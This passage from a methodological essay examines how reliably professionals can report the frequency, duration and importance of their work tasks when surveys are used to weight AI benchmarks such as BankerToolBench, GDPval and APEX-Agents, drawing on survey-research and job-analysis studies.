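This method would still describe what a task demands of a person, and an AI system may do the same task in another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of coding, where human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory but AI often succeeds by matching patterns from its training. A model could then do well at coding despite a low planning score, or fail at a task despite high scores on the capabilities it requires. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing the predictions with results at work. So far, Prunty and colleagues have checked that their method can recover the capabilities of 20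 simulated AI systems, but not that its scores predict success in real jobs.

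## Can professionals say how often and how long they do a task?

To base a blueprint on working hours, designers need to know how many times a year workers do each task and how long it takes them. Designers usually get both figures by asking, but few workers keep records that would show either. Most of the bankers who supplied these figures for BankerToolBench had also left banking, so they were describing past jobs.

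### Counting and estimating

Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, explains that people seldom recall and count every time they did something, as survey designers would like them to, unless the events are rare and important. Occasions of something they do often blend together in memory, so they recall a few fragments, work out a typical rate and multiply. In Schwarz's example, a woman asked how often she ate out in the past three months reckons that she goes every weekend and on about two other days a month, which makes six visits a month and 18 in all.

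Estimating how often a task is done from a usual rate works well if the rate is right and exceptions are rare. But much professional work comes in bursts, and people tend to estimate the past from the present. Schwarz cites studies in which people's current income and drinking heavily influenced what they reported for earlier years. A tax accountant who answers a survey in March may therefore report far more tax returns than she prepares in a year.

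A question's wording affects which method people use to answer it and what answer they reach. Schwarz and Seymour Sudman tested this by asking about restaurant visits in three ways.

| Question | How people answered | Average answer | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the past month | 62% tried to recall specific visits | 13.7 | 164 |
| Visits in the past three months | 32% tried to recall specific visits; 56% estimated | 20.5 | 82 |
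| Visits in the past three months, by type of restaurant | 54% recalled visits to some types and estimated the rest | 26.0 | 104 |

The annual total from the one-month question is twice the total from the general three-month question. Schwarz notes that researchers often assume the higher figure is more accurate, because people usually forget some visits, but they seldom check it against records. Some of the extra visits may have happened the month before.

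Asking separately about each type of restaurant raised the three-month total by 27%. This weakens one advantage of weighting by hours, which is that a task's share shouldn't depend on how finely the designer divides it. If the designer asked separately about several kinds of task B from the earlier example, and the reported total for B rose by 27%, B's share of the test would go from 49% to 55%.

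Respondents may also have different activities in mind when they answer the same question. In a British survey of newspaper readers, people took "looked at" a paper to mean anything from seeing it on a bookstall to reading it fairly fully, and they tended to ignore the question's three-month limit. Similarly, some bankers would count updating last month's model as "building a valuation model" and others wouldn't.

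People also remember some distant events, especially vivid ones, as more recent than they were. A lawyer describing the past year might include a memorable trial from 18 months ago.

People also judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind, so they over-report rare, striking events and under-report dull ones. Nurses, for example, would probably report too many resuscitations and too few chart entries. A blueprint based on their answers would give extra weight to tasks with dramatic consequences, much as if its designers had chosen to weight tasks by criticality.

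### How the answer scale affects the answer

In an experiment reported in *Response scales* (1985), Schwarz and three colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half the sample chose from answers that ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other half from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". On the lower scale, 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5% on the higher one.

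Those percentages are 11 of 68 people and 24 of 64. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be from about 7 to 36 percentage points.

Schwarz's explanation is that people assume the middle of the scale describes a typical person and place themselves relative to it. They rely on the scale more when they know less. In a later experiment, American students estimated weekly viewing on a low or a high scale. The choice of scale changed the share reporting more than ten hours by 32 percentage points when students described themselves, 37 for a close friend, and 58 for a typical undergraduate. A managing director estimating how long analysts spend on a model is in much the same position as a student guessing about a typical undergraduate.

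Watching television is frequent and unmemorable, so the effect should carry over best to similar work, such as email and record-keeping, and less to a merger model that a banker builds twice a year. If all the tasks in a survey share one scale, people who are unsure will probably choose answers near the middle, which makes common and rare tasks look more alike than they are.

A response scale can change what people think the question means. Schwarz and colleagues asked people how often they were "really irritated". People whose scale included "several times daily" later gave milder examples of irritation than people whose scale ran from several times a year to less than once every three months. O*NET's frequency scale goes up to "hourly or more often". A respondent who sees that option next to a task like "analyse data" may count every time they look at a number, whereas a scale of months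 and years would suggest that the question is about formal studies.

The effect can spread to later questions. People who had used the lower television scale reported watching less television but said that it played a bigger part in their lives. O*NET asks about a task's importance straight after its frequency, so its importance ratings could be affected in the same way.

### Comparing reports with records

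Researchers can check people's memory of how much they use a device when the device keeps a log. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their phone, social media and other digital use with automatic records. Across 66 comparisons and about 52,000 participants, reported and logged use had a correlation of 0.38.

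That correlation describes how well people's reports separate heavy users from light ones. This matters little for a blueprint, because designers average the answers for each task, so one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate. Parry and colleagues also compared group averages, which are closer to what a designer needs. The average report came within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Surveying more people would not remove these errors, because they remain after averaging.

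Reducing every report by a standard percentage wouldn't remove them either. Reports were 21% too high overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% too low to 54% too high.

Digital media use is especially hard to remember because people check their phones for seconds at a time, often while doing something else. Answering colleagues' messages follows the same pattern, so designers should be most wary of figures such as the 13.5% of working time that professionals in the APEX-Agents survey assigned to communications. Three days spent on a financial model are much easier to remember. Some of the logs are also inaccurate, because they count an app running in the background as use.

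Professionals sometimes give estimates of their working time that add up to more than 100%. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI and asked how they divided their time among activities. Impossible allocations were by far the most common sign of poor data, and METR flagged respondents if even the lowest reading of their answers added up to at least 150% of their working time.

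When the times people report add up to more than the time they worked, survey designers can rescale the answers to total 100%, as NCSBN does with nurses' overlapping hours. This gives the right shares only if people exaggerate every activity in the same proportion. If a nurse spends an hour teaching patients while giving them medication, and counts that hour under both activities, the nurse exaggerates only those two.

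### Which errors change a blueprint?

Vidgen and colleagues tested the time estimates for APEX-Agents by having experts do 96 of its tasks from scratch. These experts had neither written nor reviewed the tasks. They took 1.37 hours per task on average, and the estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but they appear to have subtracted 1.37 from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. For the 96 tasks alone, the overestimate is 0.33 hours, or 24%.

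Part of that gap may arise because the estimates were for a professional doing the task at work, whereas the benchmark supplies all the necessary files in one place.

An overestimate of 24% would inflate any estimate of the work's value in wages that was based on those hours. It would not affect a blueprint if it applied equally to every task, because each task's share of the total hours would stay the same. The table shows how several kinds of error would affect tasks A, B and C from the earlier example. Workers do A 250 times a year at half an hour each time, B 12 times at 20 hours, and C twice at 60 hours.

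| What workers report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Every duration 24% too long | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Every duration half an hour too long | 41% | 40% | 20% |
| Short tasks too long and long tasks too short (1, 15 and 30 hours) | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| A dull task too rarely and a memorable one too often (A 200 times, C three times) | 19% | 46% | 35% |

Adding half an hour to every task doubles the length of A but barely changes C. A designer can't tell from an average error, like the one in APEX-Agents, which of these patterns produced it. Estimates average 2.40 hours for law tasks and 1.36 for banking tasks. If lawyers overestimate by more than bankers do, the real difference is smaller.

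Better evidence on how well professionals order tasks by length comes from software development, where teams often estimate a job in advance and then track the time. In an Anthropic study, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used 1,000 such jobs from open-source projects. Developers' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the tracked times, where 1 would mean they put every job in the right order. The ordinary correlation was 0.67 on a logarithmic scale, which compares times by their ratios.

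Developers could therefore tell long jobs from short ones, though they made many mistakes. A blueprint should be less inaccurate than these figures suggest, because it needs only the average length of a kind of task, and random mistakes about single jobs would largely cancel out. The estimates were also forecasts, and people may be more accurate about work they have already finished.

Tamkin and McCrory mainly wanted to know whether an AI model could make the estimates instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only each job's title and description, and its rank correlation of 0.44 was close to the developers' 0.50. But it overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, the pattern that moves A to the top of the table above. Giving it ten examples with their true times raised the correlation on the logarithmic scale slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48, but lowered the rank correlation to 0.39.

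Tamkin and McCrory use Claude's estimates of how workers divide their time among O*NET tasks. Claude's figure for programmers, for instance, is that code writing and maintenance take up 23% of the working week. Their test on software jobs doesn't validate these shares, because it covers how long a job takes, not how often such jobs come up.

### When AI is part of the work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

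The same developers were much better at predicting which tasks would be long than at judging the effect of the AI tools. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They misjudged the tools' effect even though they had recorded their time after every task.

Schwarz describes a similar mistake among people who took a training course that didn't improve their skills. Afterwards, they remembered being less skilled before the course than they had said at the time. People who believe something has helped them seem to adjust their memories to fit that belief.

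This matters to a benchmark designer who wants to know how long a task takes a person without AI. Workers who now use AI for the task have to imagine doing it without AI. Suppose two kinds of work each take 100 hours, and workers use AI only for the first. If they believe AI cuts their time by 20%, they will say the first kind would take 125 hours without it. If AI actually adds 19%, it would take about 84. A test weighted by hours without AI would then give the first kind of work a 56% share instead of 46%.

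The slowdown itself applies to the AI tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which METR started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

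METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part.

Duration was also hard to measure in the second study for a new reason. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. A task may now occupy an agent for three hours and a person for 20 minutes. A survey question about duration must specify which time to report, and designers can't easily compare the answers with those from older surveys.

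Asking people to judge AI's effect more carefully has not produced consistent answers. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Two of the questions should have produced roughly matching answers but didn't. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

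### How to get better answers

Shortening the recall period encourages people to count, as the restaurant experiment showed. NCSBN uses the shortest period, asking nurses only about their last day at work. But a single day misses nearly all rare tasks. If nurses do a task twice in 250 working days, about five in a sample of 650 will have done it on that day, and chance could easily make that two or nine. It makes more sense to ask about yesterday for daily tasks and the past year for annual ones.

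Better cues can help with the longer periods. Schwarz reports that people date events more accurately when the question refers to a landmark, such as New Year's Eve or an important event in their own lives, than when it gives an ordinary calendar date. For a banker, the landmark could be the closing of a particular deal. People remember more if they start with the latest occasion and work backwards, although most prefer to go forwards. They also need time, since recalling a single event can take several seconds, but surveys typically allow less than a minute per question.

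In bounded recall, interviewers question the same people twice and use the first answers to stop them from reporting old events again. Repeated interviews are expensive, but researchers have adapted the method to a single interview.

Diaries remove most of the need to remember. Comparing them with later memories has also revealed errors that better questions might not prevent. In studies that Schwarz cites, patients in a pain-treatment programme remembered more pain from before the treatment than they had recorded at the time. Activity logs like those used to develop NCSBN's task list could also show how often professionals do a task.

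Automatic records require less effort from workers but cover less of the job. In a small project, METR (2026) used the messages that seven of its technical staff typed during one month to estimate how long they had spent working with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The records left out work with other AI tools. Screen recordings capture more but take a lot of work to label. For the 2025 trial, METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, which covered only 29% of the time the developers had worked.

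Designers could instead message workers at random moments and ask what they are doing. If 2% of the replies mention a task, it takes up about 2% of working time, and nobody has to remember or add up anything. Two hundred people who each replied five times a day for ten days would give 10,000 replies. The 95% confidence interval for that task would be about 1.7% to 2.3%, or somewhat wider because one person's replies tend to resemble each other. This method doesn't separate frequency from duration, but a blueprint based on hours needs only their product. The method's main weakness is that people ignore messages when they are busiest, as a nurse would during an emergency.

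A full diary study would cost too much for most benchmarks, but a small one could correct a larger survey. Suppose 30 of 200 respondents also keep a diary for two weeks. If their diaries imply 100 hours a year for a task and their survey answers imply 80, the designer can multiply everyone's answers for that task by 1.25. Each task needs its own correction, because applying the same one to every task would leave the blueprint unchanged. For a task that people do twice a year, the 30 diaries would contain only two or three instances. Respondents' memory would be a better source for such tasks, since people are most likely to count rare events one by one.

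## Can professionals say which tasks matter most?

A diary can show how often a nurse checks blood pressure, but no record shows how important the check is. Researchers who study jobs therefore usually test only whether people who do the same job give the same answers, which is a weaker test.

### Do workers agree with one another?

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability figures from 46 studies. Some measure agreement between raters, and others measure how consistent one rater is, usually by having the same person fill in the questionnaire again a few weeks later. On both measures, 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means none.

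Agreement between raters averaged 0.77 for specific tasks, such as "cleans teeth using a water-pick", and 0.61 for general activities, such as "supervising the work of others". Individual raters' consistency was 0.68 for tasks and 0.73 for general activities. These averages mix small panels with large ones, so Dierdorff and Wilson also estimated the agreement that panels of a fixed size would reach. The last two columns of the table give their estimates for a list of 100 tasks.

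| What raters judge about each task | Agreement between raters | Consistency of one rater | Agreement, 5 raters | Agreement, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Frequency | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Difficulty | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Time spent | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Raters agree more about importance than about time, although the evidence is limited. The agreement figure for importance, 0.77, comes from only 11 estimates and has an 80% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.87.

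People with the same job title can spend their days differently, so low agreement about time may not be a fault in the answers. Dorsey, Borman and Ackerman (1992), in *Time-Spent Responses as Time Allocation Strategies*, surveyed 580 stockbrokers, who have a lot of freedom in how they work, and treated differences between their answers as different strategies rather than errors. High agreement about importance, on the other hand, may partly reflect what everyone in a profession learns to say. Most nurses would say that safety comes first, whether or not they had thought about the particular task.

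*Exploring Factors that Influence Work Analysis Data* (DuVernet, Dierdorff and Wilson, 2015) reviewed 205 articles. It found that the results of a job study depended strongly on the kind of statement people rated, how researchers collected the ratings, the rating scale and the study's purpose. Who supplied the ratings mattered less. A benchmark designer should therefore put at least as much effort into the questions as into choosing whom to ask, such as workers or supervisors.

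### Why a stable average can be wrong

An average over many raters can be very stable even when individuals disagree. Suppose each nurse's rating of a task combines a view that all nurses share with a personal deviation from it. If the shared view accounts for a fifth of the variance, two nurses' ratings have a correlation of only 0.2. Averaging over *n* nurses keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the personal part by *n*:

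reliability of the average = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *n*)

This gives 0.56 for five nurses, 0.86 for 25 and 0.99 for 650. A second panel of 650 nurses would produce almost the same averages as the first, even though two individual nurses would often disagree.

As with reports of time, averaging does not remove mistakes that all the nurses share.

Reliability is also higher when the items on a list are very different from each other. When trained O*NET analysts rate the importance of abilities, their reliability is 0.98 for general managers and 0.99 for chief executives. But those abilities range from understanding speech to physical strength, and almost anyone would rate understanding speech as more important for a chief executive. Raters would find it harder to agree on the importance of 20 similar financial tasks.

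To check whether importance ratings are correct, researchers need something outside the survey to compare them with. In *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity*, Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019) compared importance ratings of personality traits with how well each trait predicted job performance. They had 1,533 workers and supervisors rate how important each trait was in four families of jobs. Separately, 12,210 employees took a personality test, and their supervisors rated their performance. If the importance ratings were right, the traits rated important should have predicted performance best.

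The averaged importance ratings had a reliability of 0.89. Their correlation with how well the traits predicted performance was about 0.5 in two families of retail jobs, 0.56 in customer service and −0.02 in sales. In sales, raters considered independence more important than leadership (4.26 versus 4.00 out of 5). But leadership was one of the two best predictors of performance, and more independent salespeople did slightly worse.

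Each of these correlations is based on only 16 to 21 traits, and supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance. Tasks are also easier to observe than traits, so people may judge tasks more accurately. Still, a designer who saw only the reliability figure would have had no reason to doubt the sales ratings.

Long experience did not make people's ratings more accurate. Supervisors rated more accurately than workers in some job families, as did people who said they knew the job extremely well. Dierdorff and Wilson found too few comparisons of task ratings with outside evidence to analyse. They suggest that either few researchers have made such comparisons or the results were disappointing and went unpublished.

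### How people describe their own jobs

*Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 ways descriptions of jobs can go wrong. One is that people may make their jobs sound more impressive than they are in order to look good.

*Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) reports a field experiment with 431 clerical workers at a large public organisation in the United States. About half the workers, chosen at random, got a list of tasks, such as recording phone messages. The others got the same list with "ability to" in front of each item. Workers said which items were part of their job, then rated how often each came up and how important it was.

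Workers claimed about 19% more of the abilities than of the tasks. The average difference was about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

The lists also contained 14 invented items that nobody should have claimed, such as checking documents against standards the organisation didn't use. On average, workers claimed 2.04 of the invented abilities and 1.00 of the invented tasks, so they inflated their tasks less than their abilities.

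Some of these claims were probably careless, since someone who ticks every box will claim invented items without meaning to boast. But random assignment should have put about as many careless people in each group, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why the invented abilities got twice as many claims.

A benchmark designer could do the same by adding a few invented tasks to the survey and checking whether the blueprint changes when people who claim to do them are excluded. Removing unusual answers is less promising. When Weekley and colleagues dropped ratings far from the average, the remaining ratings were no more accurate.

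Morgeson and colleagues also gave the lists to 48 supervisors and trained analysts, who had less reason to make the clerical jobs sound impressive. This group claimed abilities and tasks about equally often. The sample was small and gave only about an even chance of detecting a medium effect, but the average difference between abilities and tasks was close to zero.

Average ratings can hide this kind of inflation. Suppose 60 of 100 workers do a task and rate its importance at 5. If another 20 falsely claim to do it and rate it at 2, the average falls to 4.25, even though more people report doing the task. Surveys in which people rate only the work they have done, such as Lau and colleagues' survey of bankers, should therefore report how many people claimed each task as well as its average rating.

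Prestige could affect real tasks in the same way. A banker may prefer being someone who values companies to being someone who fixes the formatting on slides. Prestige might partly explain why workers in Prunty and colleagues' survey put problem solving well above using a computer, but the workers might also be right. Describing all tasks in equally plain words would at least avoid adding to the effect. For example, "Update the share prices in the model" is a better survey item than "maintain a dynamic valuation framework".

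There is some evidence that differences between colleagues don't much affect how they rate tasks. Bhavsar's *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings* covers 141 employees of a non-profit organisation and found that their ratings of core tasks were unrelated to their attitudes to work, conscientiousness or performance. Prestige could still bias the ratings, because everyone in an occupation may overrate the same skilled task.

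### High ratings for nearly everything

Importance ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In Morgeson and colleagues' experiment, average task ratings for the 12 parts of the clerical job ranged from 2.51 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 3. The 21 traits in Weekley and colleagues' study averaged between 3.51 and 4.51 out of 5, and ratings of NCSBN's nursing activities follow much the same pattern.

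Some of this crowding is justified, because the experts who draw up a list leave out trivial tasks. But respondents also lose nothing by calling every task "very important". Whatever the reason, a blueprint based on such ratings gives every task nearly the same share of the test.

Asking professionals to rate tasks on several scales may add less information than it seems to. Manson and colleagues tested whether workers' ratings of importance, criticality, difficulty to learn and time spent measured different things in two jobs. Only difficulty and time spent proved distinct, each in at least one of the two jobs. If importance and criticality ratings mostly reflect the same opinion, a designer who adds both to time spent counts that opinion twice.

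The overlap between frequency and importance ratings also affects designers who multiply the two. Suppose a mistake would do equal harm in a daily task and a monthly task, whose frequency ratings are 5 and 3. Respondents rate the importance of the daily task at 5 and the monthly one at 4, only because the daily task is more familiar. Frequency alone would give the daily task 1.7 times as much weight as the monthly one, but multiplying the ratings gives it 2.1 times as much (25 versus 12).

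One remedy is to have different people rate frequency and importance, so that neither rating influences the other. Another is to replace "How important is this task?" with a question about a specific consequence, such as what harm a patient would suffer if a nurse did the task badly.

### When AI might take over the task

Morgeson and colleagues told the clerical workers that their answers would only help update information used for job-related exams. The workers exaggerated even though they had little to gain from it. Morgeson and colleagues expect more distortion when pay or job grades depend on the results, but didn't test this.

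Workers could have even more reason to answer inaccurately if a survey helps AI developers choose which work to test, and perhaps later to automate. Those who fear for their jobs might leave out a task, call it unimportant, or exaggerate the judgement it needs so that it looks impossible to automate. Those who are tired of a task might overstate its value to persuade someone to build a tool for it.

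We lack direct evidence on whether workers do any of this. The closest case is METR's second productivity trial, in which many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. They did this for convenience rather than out of fear, but it still changed which tasks the researchers saw.

A few strategic answers can change an average substantially. If 100 nurses all rate a task 5 and 20 of them lower their rating to 1, the average falls to 4.2. That drop of 0.8 is half the difference between the highest and lowest averages among NCSBN's 149 activities. The median would stay at 5, but medians produce even more ties than averages do.

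Survey designers could measure how much the stated purpose affects ratings by telling a random half of the respondents that the survey will guide AI development, and the other half that it will guide the training of new staff. A large difference between the two sets of ratings would show that the purpose matters, but not which set is closer to the truth. The many former bankers in Lau and colleagues' sample have less to protect than current bankers, but their memories of the work are older.

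### Valuable to whom?

Even honest, careful people can rank tasks differently because they have different interests. The table gives invented rankings of four banking tasks, where 1 is the most valuable.

| Task | Analyst | Managing director | Client | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a pitch | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Building a valuation model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking the model for errors | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
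| Keeping the deal calendar | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The analyst puts the model first because modelling skill leads to promotion. The managing director puts pitches first because they win business. A client who has already hired the bank gets nothing from further pitches but could lose a lot of money through an error. An economist who multiplies hours by wages, as Patwardhan and colleagues do, puts checking for errors last because it is quick.

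Suppose a benchmark gave 40% of its items to the task ranked first, 30% to the second, 20% to the third and 10% to the fourth. Checking would get 40% of the items under the client's ranking and 10% under the economist's. None of the four rankings is mistaken, so a larger sample or a better scale would not resolve the disagreement. The designer has to decide whose idea of value the benchmark should represent.

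BankerToolBench prioritizes senior bankers' interests. Lau and colleagues based its tasks on requests that seniors make of juniors, and bankers judged the AI's work by answering "How close is this to something you'd send to your VP or MD?" (vice president or managing director). Everyone surveyed was a current or former banker, so clients' interests are represented only through bankers' ideas of what clients want.

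Survey questions often don't specify who should benefit from a task. O*NET asks how important a task is to "performance of your current job", which most people would probably take to mean what their employer expects. Workers and supervisors may therefore give similar answers to questions about tasks. Weekley and colleagues cite two studies, including one by Manson and colleagues, that found little difference between the two groups' answers. Clients are less likely to agree with either group. NCSBN words its question more clearly by telling nurses to consider clients' safety.

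### Questions that force a choice

Rating scales let people say that everything is important. Other formats make them choose. Suppose ten bankers consider the same four tasks. Five of them rate every task at 5, and the other five rate every task at 4, so all four tasks average 4.5. The same bankers then answer three more questions:

- **Ranking:** They put the tasks in order from 1 to 4.
- **Best–worst choice:** They pick the most and the least important task. A task's score is the number of people who picked it as most important minus the number who picked it as least important.
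- **Dividing points:** They share out 100 points among the tasks.

| Task | Average rating | Average rank | Best–worst score | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a valuation model | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 − 0 = +6 | 40 |
| Checking the model for errors | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 28 |
| Preparing a pitch | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 22 |
| Keeping the deal calendar | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0 − 7 = −7 | 10 |

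A blueprint based on the ratings would give each task 25% of the items, while one based on the points would give the model 40% and the calendar 10%. Ranks and best–worst scores show the order of the tasks, but the designer needs another rule to turn them into shares.

Forced choices can also suggest differences between tasks where none exist. If the bankers had no real preference and picked at random, each task's best–worst score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The scores of +2 and −1 could easily be chance, though +6 and −7 are hard to explain that way. With 200 bankers, chance would matter much less.

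Few studies directly compare these formats for work tasks. In a 1985 study, Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared them by asking Americans which qualities they valued in children, such as honesty and good manners. Some respondents rated the qualities and others ranked them, and the average order was much the same. If this holds for work tasks, a forced choice will mainly change how far apart the tasks score, which still matters because a blueprint's shares depend on those distances.

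The surveys described earlier fit this pattern, since scores are much further apart in Prunty and colleagues' ranking of activities than in NCSBN's importance ratings. But the two surveys cover different work, and the ranking's scores are further apart partly because every activity outside a person's top five gets a zero.

Asking people to compare tasks may not be enough. Manson and colleagues tried both absolute scales and relative ones, which ask how a task compares with the rest of the job, and got similar results. Someone using a relative scale can still rate every task "above average", which a ranking would prevent.

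Dividing points produces shares directly, but it is harder for respondents. Their shares don't always add up to 100%, so the questionnaire should enforce the total. People also tend to use round numbers, which hides small differences. Both dividing points and ranking become impractical with long lists, such as a list of 149 nursing activities.

Best–worst choices work better for long lists because each person sees only a few tasks at a time. If 650 nurses each answered ten questions with four activities in each, each of the 149 activities would appear about 174 times. Statistical models can then place all the activities on one scale, even though no nurse has seen the whole list.

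None of these formats shows whether the tasks matter in absolute terms. Four trivial tasks would get the same spread of points as four vital ones, and a lawyer's 40 points can't be compared with a nurse's. It therefore makes sense to use a rating question to remove trivial tasks, then forced choices to compare the rest.

A designer could use willingness to pay as a common unit for comparing tasks across professions. The designer could ask a managing director how much the bank would pay each month for a service that did a task to a senior banker's standard. If the answers were $8,000 for valuation models and $2,000 for deal calendars, the bank would value the first task four times as much as the second. The designer could then compare these amounts with a hospital manager's answers about nursing tasks.

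People tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with actual payments across 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual of 1.35. As with reported hours, this distorts a blueprint only if people exaggerate some prices more than others.

The answers also depend on how much money respondents can spend. An analyst can't commit the bank's money, and a poor patient may offer little for care that is worth a great deal to them. The amount someone would pay to have a task done for them is also not quite the same as how much they value the task. A managing director might offer nothing for a machine that phones clients, because the clients value hearing from the managing director personally.

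## Whom and what do the surveys leave out?

Better survey questions can't make up for missing respondents or unlisted tasks. Benchmark designers usually recruit professionals through their existing channels, which reach some parts of an occupation more easily than others.

### Who answers

Lau and colleagues recruited bankers for their job task analysis from inside and outside Handshake AI's network, but only from leading banks. The 172 bankers who produced the tasks all came from that network, and most had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs or Lazard. Mercor surveyed its own pool for APEX-Agents. *JobBench* draws its experts from Prolific and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

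Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks for GDPval. They looked for a record of promotion, recognition and management, and the average expert had 14 years' experience. Such people should be good judges of quality, but they aren't typical workers. This matters for GDPval's dollar values, which depend on the experts' estimates of how long tasks take. If an expert reports four hours for a task that takes a typical worker six, then at $40 an hour the task counts for $160, although an employer would pay a typical worker $240 to do it.

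In BankerToolBench's job task analysis, 73% of respondents had left banking. O*NET requires its occupation experts to have recent experience of the job, but BankerToolBench reports no such limit. Former bankers may still describe the job well. About half of all respondents had only one or two years' experience, and someone who left an analyst job last year probably remembers it better than a managing director who did it a decade ago. But someone who left eight years ago would describe work done with different software.

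Lau and colleagues could check this by comparing the ratings of their roughly 50 current and 140 former bankers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on the eight-point frequency scale, a gap of about 0.65 points between the two groups would be statistically significant. The comparison would be less precise for workflows that only some of the bankers had done.

O*NET finds most of its respondents through workplaces instead of relying on volunteers. Its staff set targets for region, industry and size of employer, so that the workers surveyed in an occupation resemble its workforce in these respects. They leave out industries where the occupation is rare, because few employers there would have anyone to survey. To see whether this distorts the results, they took 18 occupations for which they had covered at least 80% of workers, and recalculated the estimates using only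 industries that employ half of each occupation's workers. The differences were small and went in both directions.

This is somewhat reassuring for benchmark designers, since a survey can miss many employers and still give much the same answers. But an employer's prestige may be more closely related to the work than its industry is. A junior banker at a small regional firm probably spends more time selling family businesses, and less on takeovers of listed companies, than one at Goldman Sachs.

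### How the mix of respondents affects a blueprint

Lau and colleagues' two surveys reached different mixes of bankers. In the value survey, 43% of respondents specialised in mergers, compared with 58% in the job task analysis, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The table uses invented hours for three kinds of work to show how much such a gap could matter.

| Work | Hours a year, merger bankers | Hours a year, other bankers | Share of test if 58% are merger bankers | Share of test if 43% are |
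|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger models | 300 | 50 | 39% | 31.5% |
| Pitches | 150 | 150 | 30% | 30% |
| Financing analysis | 50 | 300 | 31% | 38.5% |

Changing from the first mix of bankers to the second makes financing analysis the largest category instead of merger models, even though each banker's answers stay the same. To convert the first mix into the second, a designer would weight each merger banker's answers by 0.74 (43 ÷ 58) and everyone else's by 1.36 (57 ÷ 42). Banks' staffing figures would show which mix is more accurate.

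In BankerToolBench, people rated only work they had done, so the ratings of merger models come mostly from merger specialists. This should weaken the effect of the sample's mix of specialisms on the ratings. But the designers also divided the tasks among specialisms, and the sample's mix can affect the benchmark through that division too.

Reweighting works only for groups in the sample, so it can't supply the views of bankers outside the 15 chosen firms. Lau and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark centres on the United States, so its results may not carry over to banks elsewhere.

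### Commercial interests

Handshake AI and Mercor benefit if a benchmark shows that a profession is lucrative and that AI is still bad at it, because AI developers then have a reason to buy more expert data. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of their tasks and tested the models on the other 20. The best training method raised one model's score from 1% to 13% and the other's from 3% to 14%. The researchers ask developers not to train on the benchmark itself. The experiment is useful research but also good publicity for a company that can provide similar tasks.

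A commercial interest doesn't show that a result is wrong. OpenAI sells AI models, yet it reported that a competitor's model came first on GDPval.

Lau and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Handshake AI, which supported the work. Readers would learn more from knowing how many survey respondents came from Handshake's network, whether the company had paid those respondents for other work, and how they rated each workflow. Readers could then recalculate the blueprint without them, but still wouldn't know what a differently recruited sample would have said.

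An outside team could check whether recruitment or commercial interest affected the results by sending the same questionnaire to bankers recruited through employers or professional associations. If 200 people each took half an hour, the survey would take 100 hours of their time, less than 2% of the time bankers spent producing BankerToolBench's tasks. If the two blueprints differed by only a few percentage points, readers could worry much less about both problems. Both surveys could still miss the same work, because respondents would be rating the same list.

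### Work that is missing from the list

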